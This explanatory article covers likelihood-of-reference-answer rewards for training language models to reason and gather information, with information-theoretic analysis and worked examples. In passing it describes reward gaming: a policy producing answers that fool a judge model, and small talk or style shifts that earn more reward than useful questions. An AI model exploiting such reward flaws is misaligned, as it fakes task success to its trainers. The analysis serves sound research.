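# Likelihood of a reference answer as a reward signal for information gathering

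## What the reward is and how it is computed

Large language models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes text, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. The likelihood of a reference answer is one such reward, and it suits tasks for which a good answer is already available. It measures how much the model's text, such as a chain of reasoning or a series of questions to a user, raises the probability that a language model assigns to that answer.

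The policy is the model being trained, and the trace is the text it is rewarded for. The reference answer is the known target text, which may be a number, a paragraph or a whole chapter. The scorer is the model that assigns a probability to the reference answer. It can be a separate model with frozen weights, or the policy itself.

Many tasks have a good reference answer but no program that can check a new one. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer. Its example is a long mathematical proof in ordinary prose, which a program cannot check just by matching it against the proof on file. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses the next chapter of a published novel as the reference answer. Fiction is even harder to check, because nobody could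 write a rule for what makes a different chapter correct.

When a rule can determine whether an answer is correct, developers usually train with a right-or-wrong checker, a program that extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the reference, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well in mathematics and coding, though the rules have to treat 8/5 and 1.6 as the same answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLPR* that the variety of natural language makes such rules impossible to write for free-form answers. Another option is a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the new answer is good enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that the judge has to be strong and takes up memory throughout training, and that the model being trained may learn to produce answers that fool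 it.

The likelihood reward avoids both problems because it scores only the reference answer, never the policy's own. However, a trace that leads towards a good answer very different from the reference may earn little reward, whereas a judge can accept such an answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training signals, that a single reference may cover only part of the range of acceptable answers.

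### One computation, step by step

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The reward uses only these probabilities.

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a school arithmetic question. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre; how many bolts does it take in total? Suppose the reference answer is "3 bolts" and that it is two tokens long. The probabilities below are invented.

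First, the policy writes a trace, such as "half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3". The training code replaces any final answer the policy gave with the reference answer. It then runs the question, the trace and the reference answer through the scorer in one forward pass, and reads off the probability of each token in the reference answer given the text before it. The scorer therefore predicts "bolts" after the correct "3", even if it would have generated "4" itself. This practice is called teacher forcing. One pass yields all the probabilities because every token is known in advance, whereas generating an answer takes one step per token. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, count this among the method's practical advantages, since training no longer has to sample an answer.

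The code also scores the reference answer with the trace left out.

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "3" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "bolts" after "3" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −3.00 | −0.92 |
| Perplexity | 4.47 | 1.58 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. For an answer of several hundred tokens that product is too small to handle comfortably, so the code adds logarithms instead. The result, the log-probability, is zero for a certainty and falls further below zero as the text becomes less likely. With x for the question, z for the trace and a for the reference answer, the likelihood gain is

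gain = log p(a | x, z) − log p(a | x)

In the example, the gain is −0.92 − (−3.00) = 2.08 nats, using natural logarithms. In base 2 the same gain is 3 bits. Bits are easier to interpret because each one represents a doubling of the probability, which here rose eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a trace that moved the answer from 0.005 to 0.04 would also gain 3 bits, although the scorer would still give the answer a very low probability. The gain can also be negative. Chen and colleagues compare their good rationale with a bad one, which takes 2 bolts of each colour and arrives at 4. If that rationale halved the probability of "3 bolts" to 0.025, the gain would be −1 bit.

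Perplexity expresses the same quantity per token, as the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 4.47 means that the scorer's uncertainty about each token was, on average, about the same as in a choice among four or five equally likely candidates. Gurung and Lapata define their reward by the percentage fall in perplexity. The fall in the robe example is 65 per cent, far more than a plan can achieve for thousands of words of fiction. They give the full reward for a fall of 2 per cent.

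A short or predictable answer is probable whatever the policy writes, so Yu and colleagues subtract a base score, which is the answer's score without the trace. This removes the influence of the question and the reference answer. Gurung and Lapata use a frozen scorer, so the base score never changes and they can compute it once, before training. When the policy is also the scorer, the scores with and without the trace both shift as its weights change. Published versions of the reward also differ in whether they take logarithms and whether they divide by the length of the answer.

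Swapping in the reference answer can change the last token of the trace, because the tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows them. The scorer would then receive a slightly different token sequence from the one the policy generated. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace one character early, just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer, where the tokenizer splits the text the same way whichever answer follows.

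### From a score to a change in the model

A reward by itself changes nothing. The usual way to act on it is policy-gradient training. The algorithm samples a trace, computes its reward, and nudges the policy's weights in the direction that makes that trace more probable, or less probable if the result was poor. In symbols, the update is proportional to

A · ∇ log π(z | x)

Here π(z | x) is the probability the policy gives to its own trace, and ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the trace did than expected.

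Most methods here estimate the expected gain from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four traces for the robe question, with gains of 3, 1, 0 and −1 bits. The average is 0.75, so the group-relative advantages are 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75. Training makes the third trace less likely, even though it did no harm, because its gain is below average. Two versions are common. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group, which turns the best trace's 2.25 into about 1.5. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each trace with the average of the others only. The other three gains average zero, so the best trace has an advantage of 3.

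The score without the trace is the same for all four attempts, so subtracting it shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The subtraction does matter when a designer cuts off negative rewards, applies thresholds, or compares gains across prompts.

A graded reward can help on hard questions. If none of the four attempts in the group ended in the right answer, a right-or-wrong checker would give each a reward of zero, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. The likelihood reward can still rank the attempts. *GeneralThinker* (2026) cites the sparseness of right-or-wrong rewards as its reason for scoring the true answer's log-probability instead.

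When the policy is also the scorer, several methods, including those of Zhou et al., Tang et al. and Chen et al., add a second term to the update to train the policy directly to produce the reference answer after its trace. Other methods replace policy gradients with fine-tuning. They sample several traces and train the model to imitate the one with the highest score.

### How the method developed

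The idea grew out of attempts to train models on their own reasoning. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write rationales, fine-tuned it on those that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treated the rationale as a hidden variable and aimed to maximise the probability of the correct answer averaged over all possible rationales, but its algorithm, TRICE, still counted each rationale as right or wrong. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) used graded probabilities. It had a model insert short thoughts into ordinary web text and rewarded each thought for how well it predicted the true next tokens compared with other thoughts at the same spot. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to conversations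 with a user, and LaTRO (Chen and colleagues, 2024) rewarded reasoning by the policy's own log-probability for the known answer. Several methods from 2025 need no verifier, including JEPO (Tang and colleagues), VR-CLI (Gurung and Lapata), VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) and RLPR (Yu and colleagues). Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several of these methods in February 2026, and later that year *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a likelihood gain to agents that use tools. Most of the experiments in this line of work used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

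### Reasoning, and going out to get facts

The formula is the same whether the trace is a chain of reasoning or a conversation, but it measures different things in the two cases. When the policy reasons, it writes the whole trace itself, so all the information in the trace comes from the question or the policy's weights. The robe question, for example, contains all the facts needed to answer it. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues accept that an optimal language model would gain nothing from writing out such thoughts, but they argue that real models do gain because reasoning breaks a difficult computation into smaller steps. A likelihood gain from reasoning therefore measures useful work on facts the policy already has.

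When the policy asks questions or searches, part of the trace comes from a source other than the policy. Andukuri and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a pasta recipe and has not mentioned being vegetarian. GPT-4 receives both the task and a description of the user, and writes a personalised response that serves as the reference answer. The policy receives only the task and cannot infer from it that the user is vegetarian, so it has to ask. It questions another model, which plays the user and knows the description, for at most three turns. A frozen copy of the policy from before training then scores the reference answer given the conversation. As a control, the same copy scores the reference answer given the task alone. For each pairing of task and user, the trainers simulate ten conversations and fine-tune the policy on the best one.

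Deng and colleagues apply the reward to single questions. Their policy runs alongside an agent that handles requests from simulated retail customers, and after each of the agent's tool calls it may ask the customer one question or stay silent. The reward is the increase in the average per-token log-probability of the customer's true goal from before the exchange to after it. If the policy stays silent, the two values are identical and the reward is zero, whereas a question that leads to a lower log-probability gets a negative reward. Deng and colleagues equate this reward with pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown.

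Training search agents involves a similar choice of reward. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares two methods. Search-R1 rewards an exact match between the agent's final answer and the true one. IGPO adds a reward at each turn, equal to the increase in the true answer's log-probability since the previous turn. If the scorer's weights are held fixed, these per-turn rewards sum to the total increase over the search, so IGPO divides the credit for that increase among the turns that produced it.

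When a policy gathers facts from an outside source, its reward also depends on the replies it receives. In the method of *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a frozen model scores what a simulated user's reply contributes, so a reply that contradicts the user's real intent can shrink the reward for a useful question or turn it negative. The risk is greater with small simulators. In a hand check of eight ambiguous cases, a simulator with 7 billion parameters replied in line with the hidden intent in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. A simulator can also be too helpful. If it reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the policy can earn the reward without learning what to ask. Deng and colleagues therefore train against a strict simulator, which releases task-specific facts only when the question is specific and relevant.

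## Theory: how the reward relates to information gain

Deng and colleagues treat the rise in the true goal's log-probability as a measure of how much a user's reply reveals. This measure is exact if the scorer's probabilities match the true ones both before and after the exchange, but no language model meets that standard. With a real scorer, the reward is the information in the trace plus the trace's net effect on the scorer's errors. The information part is zero when the policy only reasons.

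### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by surprise. An outcome of probability P has a surprise of log 1/P, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 2 bits for a one-in-four chance. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise over all possible outcomes.

Suppose a user wants a pasta recipe, and four diets are equally likely: vegan, vegetarian, fish but no meat, and no restrictions. The entropy is 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the diet. If "no restrictions" had a probability of 0.7 and the other diets 0.1 each, the entropy would be about 1.36 bits.

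Mutual information is the average fall in entropy that comes from observing something else. For a reference answer A and a trace Z, given the question x, it is

I(A; Z | x) = H(A | x) − H(A | x, Z)

Information gain is never negative and cannot exceed the entropy at the start. A conversation of any length can convey at most 2 bits about which of the four diets the user has.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied this idea to comparing and designing experiments. The experimenter starts with a prior probability for each possible state of the world and updates it to a posterior after seeing the result. The expected information gain is the fall in entropy from prior to posterior, averaged over the possible results. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list optimal design among the common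 uses of Lindley's measure. Asking a user a question is also an experiment, with the reply as its result.

Deng and colleagues would ideally choose questions by this measure, but they cannot compute it because it averages over every goal a user might have and every reply the user might give, all in free text. They can compute their reward from only the true goal and one reply.

What connects the reward to the ideal is the logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster states a probability q for every outcome and earns log q of the outcome that occurs. If the outcomes really follow the probabilities p, the average score is

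−H(p) − D(p ‖ q)

where D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log p/q under the true probabilities. It is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. With four equally likely diets, an accurate forecaster averages −2 bits. One who puts 0.7 on a single diet and 0.1 on each of the others averages −2.62. The likelihood gain is the change in the scorer's logarithmic score when the trace becomes available.

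### The gain with an ideal scorer

Let p stand for the true probabilities, and suppose the scorer outputs exactly these. The policy asks the user a question u and gets a reply r. The likelihood gain is then

log p(a | x, u, r) − log p(a | x)

Deng and colleagues expand the first term with Bayes' theorem:

p(a | x, u, r) = p(r | a, x, u) · p(a | x, u) / p(r | x, u)

They then replace p(a | x, u) with p(a | x), on the grounds that the user's goal exists before anyone asks about it. The two copies of p(a | x) cancel, which leaves

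gain = log [ p(r | a, x, u) / p(r | x, u) ]

The gain is the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the reference answer. It compares how likely the reply is from a user with this goal and how likely it is from users in general. If the policy asks a vegetarian about meat and fish, the user will certainly reply "I eat neither." Half of all users would give the same reply, so the ratio is 2 and the gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probability of the reference answer gives the same result, because the reply raises the probability of "vegetarian" from one quarter to one half.

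The replacement step requires that the goal be fixed in advance and that the policy write its question without seeing the reference answer. A policy that had seen the answer could state it in the question, and the scorer's probability would rise sharply before the user replied. Everything that follows relies on the same assumption, that given x, only the replies or search results can provide new information about the reference answer. The user simulator does know the goal, since its replies supply that information.

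The average of pointwise mutual information over the joint distribution of goals and replies is their mutual information, which is Lindley's expected information gain for the question. So with an ideal scorer, each likelihood gain is an unbiased estimate of the expected information gain, which Deng and colleagues could not compute.

The training reward is divided by the number of tokens in the goal, but the derivation leaves this out. For a single goal, the division only changes the reward's scale. Across goals of different lengths, however, the average reward is no longer the mutual information, because a bit learned about a short goal raises the reward more than a bit learned about a long one.

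### Good questions with bad results

Even an ideal scorer can give a good question a negative reward. Suppose the policy asks whether the user likes the local steakhouse. Users without dietary restrictions say yes with probability 0.7, and users in each of the other three groups say yes with probability 0.1.

| Reply | Share of users | Gain if the user has no restrictions | Gain for any other diet |
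|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | +1.49 bits | −1.32 bits |
| No | 75% | −1.32 bits | +0.26 bits |

The question's expected gain is 0.24 bits, while the figures in the table are realised gains. Only the expected gain has to be non-negative. When a vegetarian truthfully says yes, the realised gain is −1.32 bits, because the reply makes "vegetarian" less probable. That update is correct given the reply, but in this case true evidence favours the wrong answer. Policy-gradient training uses realised gains and relies on many samples to average out such cases.

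Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, draw the same distinction for search agents. They consider a negative realised gain a useful penalty because it discourages retrievals that return misleading or poisoned documents. Their view is reasonable when the policy could have chosen a better source, but in the steakhouse case the penalty is noise.

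A reward should track the probability of the correct answer, not just the fall in entropy, because entropy can fall while the scorer's belief moves away from the truth. When the vegetarian says yes, the scorer's entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36. A reward for reduced uncertainty would therefore be 0.64 bits, while the log-ratio on the correct answer is −1.32. Under an ideal scorer, the two rewards have the same average, 0.24 bits, but can differ on an individual trace. With a real model, the averages can also differ, since the model may repeatedly become confident in wrong answers.

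### What a real scorer adds

A real scorer outputs its own probabilities, written q, which differ from p. The average surprise of the reference answer under q is the cross-entropy. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use a likelihood reward during pretraining, where the model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of a document. They prove that the average reward for a given thought equals the reduction in cross-entropy from predicting with the thought instead of without it.

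The formula for the logarithmic score takes this one step further, because it splits any cross-entropy into the true entropy and a divergence. That divergence is the calibration gap. The average surprise is

- before the trace: H(A | x) + D[ p(a | x) ‖ q(a | x) ]
- after the trace: H(A | x, Z) + the average of D[ p(a | x, z) ‖ q(a | x, z) ]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

expected likelihood gain = mutual information + calibration gap before the trace − expected calibration gap after it

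An ideal scorer has no gap in either state, so only the mutual information remains. The gaps also cancel if the scorer is equally wrong before and after. Otherwise, the reward also includes the difference between the two gaps.

The recipe example shows how large the extra part can be. Suppose every reference answer is in a chatty style, to which the scorer at first gives a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that there is one recipe per diet, and that the scorer treats style and diet as independent. The scorer then starts by giving the reference answer a probability of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The true probability is 0.25, so the calibration gap is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

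| Exchange | Scorer's probability afterwards | Mutual information | Gap before | Gap after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question halves the possible diets | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 bit |
| The same question, but the reply has no effect on the scorer | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 1 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 0 bits |
| Small talk raises the style probability to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 3 bits |

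Small talk receives three times the reward of the useful question, although it conveys nothing about the diet. Even a question that identified the diet completely would receive only 2 bits. The middle row shows the opposite error, in which the user supplies real information but the reward is zero because the scorer does not use it.

Subtracting the score without the trace does not solve the problem, because that score includes the low style probability, and any trace that corrects it is rewarded for the difference. Unlike mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy, this gain has no upper limit. If the scorer gives the style a probability of one in a thousand, a trace can gain almost 10 bits by correcting it. Long reference answers make this worse, since style affects nearly every token while a fact may affect only a few. A trace that makes each of 200 tokens 2 per cent more probable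 gains 5.7 bits.

Style is sometimes relevant. If half the users wanted chatty recipes and half wanted terse ones, learning which kind this user preferred would provide information about the reference answer. In the example, all the references were chatty, so there was nothing to learn about style. How much real scorers respond to style is an empirical question.

Two worked cases from Deng and colleagues show the gap in an actual model. A retail customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers, and the policy has no information about how the customer will pay. A question that only asks for confirmation lowers the goal's average log-probability per token from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. An ideal scorer's value would not have changed, since the reply only repeats known preferences. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer context. A question about payment gets a gift card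 number and earns +0.65. The error is small relative to the useful signal in these cases, but Deng and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they may not be typical. The second reply also repeats the description of the sneakers from the goal text, and a single score does not isolate the card number's contribution to the 0.65.

One remedy is to score meanings instead of exact wording. Hu and colleagues sample several answers from the policy and group those that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as the same answer. Their reward is the log-ratio of the correct group's probability with and without the retrieved evidence. A trace then gains little reward by making one phrasing more likely than another. The drawback is that training again has to generate and compare answers. The method also suits short factual answers better than long ones such as a chapter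 of a novel, because two sampled chapters will hardly ever imply each other.

### Reasoning without new facts

A policy that only reasons receives no replies or documents, so it gains no information about hidden facts. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) states formally that if a fixed model writes a chain of thought using only its inputs and independent randomness, the mutual information between that chain and any hidden fact, given the inputs, is zero. A fact that the model recalls from its weights counts as already known, because the weights are fixed.

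In their example, a pupil calculates (−2)² and gets −4. The pupil may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4, so a tutor cannot work out from the answer alone which one the pupil made. A second exercise, such as (−3)², can distinguish them, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6.

Because the mutual information is zero, the whole expected gain comes from the change in the calibration gap. The theorem in *RLP* implies the same result. A thought does not change what comes next in a document, so the true entropy is the same in both cross-entropies and cancels. *RLP* nevertheless calls its reward information gain, and *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses the term for the rise in the correct answer's expected log-probability over one reasoning step. *Information Gain-based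 Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains search agents, states that it uses the term only in the operational sense of a rise in the answer's likelihood.

The robe question has a single correct answer, so its true entropy is zero and the scorer's surprisal is all calibration gap. The whole gain of 3 bits came from the trace narrowing that gap from 4.32 bits to 1.32.

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) explain how intermediate steps can help a limited predictor in this way. Encyclopaedia pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France's capital with a climate. A model trained on such pages may therefore answer "What is the climate of France's capital?" better if it first writes "Paris". Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which training shows the model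 only neighbouring pairs. The best predictor under their training objective outputs a uniform guess for distant pairs because it has learned nothing about them. An estimate that goes through the variables in between has a smaller error because it uses relationships the predictor did learn. They also trained language models from scratch on artificial networks of 100 variables, and found that intermediate steps helped only when the training samples showed closely related variables together.

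The equation does not distinguish correct arithmetic about a robe from small talk about pasta, because both earn their reward through the calibration gap. Usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), separates the two.

They start from a set of predictors, V, which might contain every model that fine-tuning a given network can produce. The uncertainty about an outcome Y is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which this minimum falls when the predictors may also use an input X:

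I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the set V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It holds as much Shannon information as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a language model can predict hardly anything from it until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add Shannon information to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees with that description, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any new information. The paper also discusses a conditional form of V-information, which is suited to measuring what a trace adds to a known question.

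Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define the measure for single cases. They fine-tune one model to predict the outcome with the input and a second model to predict it without, and subtract the log-probabilities:

PVI(x → y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model with the input and g is the model without it. PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and its average is V-information, just as the average of pointwise mutual information is mutual information. The PVI of a single example can again be negative. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some of the examples with the lowest PVI were mislabeled, which suggests that a faulty reference answer could give a sound trace a negative reward.

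The formula has the same form as the likelihood gain, but its predictors are fitted to the data. A model fitted to the recipe data without any traces would learn that the references are always chatty and give that style a probability of 1, so small talk would have zero usable information. The robe calculation would keep its usable information as long as no predictor in V could produce the sum in one step. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is zero whenever input and outcome are independent, but the proof depends on using the best predictor in each condition, and a frozen scorer is not the best predictor in either. The likelihood gain of a reasoning trace therefore only approximates usable information, and the approximation is poor where a little fitting would have given the scorer the same information as the trace.

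Training the scorer on reference answers should narrow the difference, because the scorer then learns their usual style. Some of the methods that use the policy as the scorer do this. Examples in the prompt could have a similar effect. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates PVI using such examples instead of fine-tuning, and mentions earlier work that used PVI to assess rationales.

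Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that AlphaZero learned superhuman play from only the rules of its games, although by Shannon's measure the games it generated contained almost no information beyond those rules. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can absorb from a dataset into its weights. Usable information matches a likelihood reward more closely, because the reward always targets a particular answer, while epiplexity does not depend on which task the structure might serve.

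### Adding up the turns

When a trainer rewards each turn separately, as IGPO does for search agents, the rewards add up to the total increase because the intermediate scores cancel. If s₀ is the log-probability of the reference answer at the start and s₁, s₂ and so on are its values after each turn, then over T turns

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀

This sum telescopes for any scorer with fixed weights, even a poorly calibrated one. A policy earns 2 bits whether it asks which of the four diets applies or asks two yes-or-no questions worth 1 bit each, so splitting a question earns no extra reward.

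*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) describes an idealised version in terms of possible worlds. Each fact in a dialogue eliminates the worlds that contradict it, and the gain of a turn is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of worlds before the turn to the number after it. A repeated fact eliminates no further worlds, so it adds no gain.

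The gains from each turn add up to the total change in score, but this doesn't determine how to divide the credit among turns. If each turn is credited only with its own gain, then when two searches return the same fact, the first gets all the credit. When two clues are decisive together but useless separately, the turn that finds the second gets all the credit. For this reason, some methods credit each turn with its own gain plus all later gains. Without discounting, this equals the final score minus the score just before that turn.

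Normalising each turn's reward breaks the cancellation. According to *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026), IGPO pools the rewards from all turns of all traces for the same prompt, subtracts the pool's mean from each, and divides by the standard deviation. A trace with T turns has the mean subtracted T times, so its total reward depends on the number of turns.

Suppose the mean is 0.5 bits and the standard deviation is 1, and ignore the separate reward for the final answer. A single question worth 2 bits then counts for 1.5. Two questions worth 1 bit each count for 0.5 apiece, or 1.0 together, so splitting the question lowers the total by 0.5. If most turns in the pool had negative gains and the mean were −0.5, the single question would count for 2.5 and the pair for 3.0, so splitting would raise the total by 0.5.

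IGPO also discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor that can be less than 1 before adding them to earlier turns. With a factor of 0.9, two bits gained in successive turns are worth 1.9 to the first turn, while a question that gained both at once would be worth 2. *A²TGPO* compares each turn only with turns at the same position in other traces, and divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of terms. This keeps the advantages on a similar scale but does not restore the telescoping sum. *CIGPO* (2026) takes its log-probability differences from a frozen model and does not discount across turns.

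Ignoring negative gains would be worse than either, because a policy could repeatedly lower the answer's probability in one turn, raise it in the next, and be rewarded for each increase. The practical reward of Hu and colleagues also departs from the telescoping sum, since it compares each retrieval with a prompt that contains no retrieved facts instead of with the previous turn. A second search that adds nothing can then be rewarded for evidence the first one found.

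### Information and decisions

Information gain does not measure how much is at stake. Lindley says that his measure is for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. Suppose one user in a hundred has a nut allergy. A question about nuts has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits, because the reply is nearly always no, while the question that halves the diets has an expected gain of 1 bit. Someone cooking for a stranger should still ask about nuts first. Conversely, if a user has already settled on pasta with tomato sauce, dinner is the same under all four diets, so knowing the diet has no value for the decision.

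Which details earn reward depends partly on the reference answer. When the reference describes the user's goal or profile, as it does for Deng and colleagues, every detail in the description earns reward, whether or not the agent needs it. When the reference is an ideal response, such as the recipe, an ideal scorer gives no reward for details that would leave the response unchanged. This reward is closer to the value of information for a decision, but it still measures how much more probable the response became, not how much harm a wrong one would do.

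*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on how much a user's feedback raises the log-probability of the agent's next action, compared with a version of the conversation in which a placeholder replaces the feedback. The paper also calls this information gain, but it is information about what the agent will do and involves no reference answer. Feedback that misleads the agent can produce as high a reward as feedback that helps it, so the paper combines this reward with one for completing the task.

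Their theory includes a minimum for success. To identify one of M equally likely intentions with an error rate of at most δ, the agent needs a total expected gain of at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For four diets and an error rate of 10 per cent, this comes to 1.37 bits. The theorem treats the gain as exact mutual information, which requires the agent's behaviour under the placeholder to match its average behaviour over all the feedback it might have received. If the two differ, the reward overstates the mutual information by the divergence between them. A measured total of 1.37 bits may then contain less information than the task requires.

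## Theory: what training on the reward optimises

Training raises a policy's average reward. When the reward is the log-probability of the reference answer, that average is a lower bound on the log of the answer's total probability across all possible traces. The proof treats the trace as a hidden variable because a dataset of questions and answers does not record the reasoning or conversation that could connect them.

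### The lower bound

Let π(z | x) be the probability that the policy writes trace z, and p(a | x, z) the scorer's probability of the reference answer after it. The probability of reaching the reference answer by any route is

P(a | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

This marginal probability, P(a | x), is an average over traces. It differs from p(a | x), the score when the scorer sees only the question. If one model is both policy and scorer, P(a | x) is how often the model would produce the reference answer word for word over many runs. Chen and colleagues relate it to self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote on the final answer. With enough samples, each answer's share of the vote approaches its marginal probability.

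The natural goal is to maximise log P(a | x), but there are far too many traces to sum over, and the logarithm of an average over a few samples is a biased estimate. Jensen's inequality offers a substitute. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

log P(a | x) = log E_z[ p(a | x, z) ] ≥ E_z[ log p(a | x, z) ]

The right-hand side is the average log-probability reward. Suppose a policy writes two traces equally often, and the scorer gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.001 after the other. The average probability is 0.4505, and its logarithm is −0.80. The average of the two logarithms is −3.51, so the bound is 2.71 nats too low.

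Tang and colleagues express this gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's distribution over traces and the posterior, which is the distribution of traces given that the answer is the reference. In the example, the posterior puts 99.9 per cent on the good trace, while the policy puts 50 per cent on it. The gap is zero only if every trace the policy writes makes the answer equally likely. The average reward can therefore rise because the answer becomes more probable, or because the traces differ less in how probable they make it.

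If the trace is a conversation, z includes the user's replies. These do not depend on the policy's weights, so training adjusts only the policy's own words. If a simulated user is given the goal, its replies also depend on that goal, so the average of p(a | x, z) is no longer a marginal probability. After perfect questions, this average could be 1 for every possible goal. Jensen's inequality still holds, but the bound applies to the chance that the scorer would produce the user's goal given a conversation with that user.

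### TRICE, LaTRO and JEPO

The same argument works if the traces come from some other distribution q. Let π₀ be the distribution that defines the marginal. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum, then applying Jensen's inequality, gives

log Σ_z π₀(z | x) · p(a | x, z) ≥ E_{z∼q}[ log p(a | x, z) ] − D(q ‖ π₀)

Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound. TRICE, LaTRO and JEPO differ mainly in how they choose q and π₀ and how they deal with the gap.

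In the simplest form of JEPO, both distributions are the current policy, so the divergence is zero and the first bound remains. Tang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid training a second large model to approximate the posterior.

In LaTRO, q is the current policy and π₀ is the model before training, so the divergence penalises traces that are unlikely under the original model. Without this penalty, and with a fixed scorer, the best policy for a single question would always write the highest-scoring trace. With a penalty of weight 1, the best policy writes each trace with probability proportional to π₀(z | x) · p(a | x, z), which is the posterior under the original model. Training then keeps several good traces in use. Tang and colleagues also add a divergence penalty to JEPO and show that a weight of 1 gives a bound of this form. In practice they use a weight of 0.001, far below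 what the bound requires.

TRICE tries to sample from the posterior itself, where there is no gap. Phan and colleagues show that the gradient of log P(a | x) is the average of ∇ log π(z | x) over the posterior. Because they count each rationale as right or wrong, the posterior is the policy's distribution restricted to correct rationales. TRICE stores one rationale per question and replaces it whenever a new sample is correct. If the policy answers a question correctly one time in twenty, a replacement takes about twenty attempts, and the stored rationale keeps the question in training until then. Phan and colleagues interpret *STaR* as a biased version of this procedure that gives difficult questions too little weight. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, derive the same identity for verified solutions,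 showing that imitating the model's own correct attempts follows, on average, the gradient of its log success probability.

On hard questions, the policy may rarely write a trace that leads to the answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) also points out that a correct trace can get a low reward because it leads to a different wording of the answer. To address these problems, it conditions q on the reference answer when generating the trace. Such a trace could just state the answer, but the divergence term penalises this if the policy would not have written the same trace without the reference answer.

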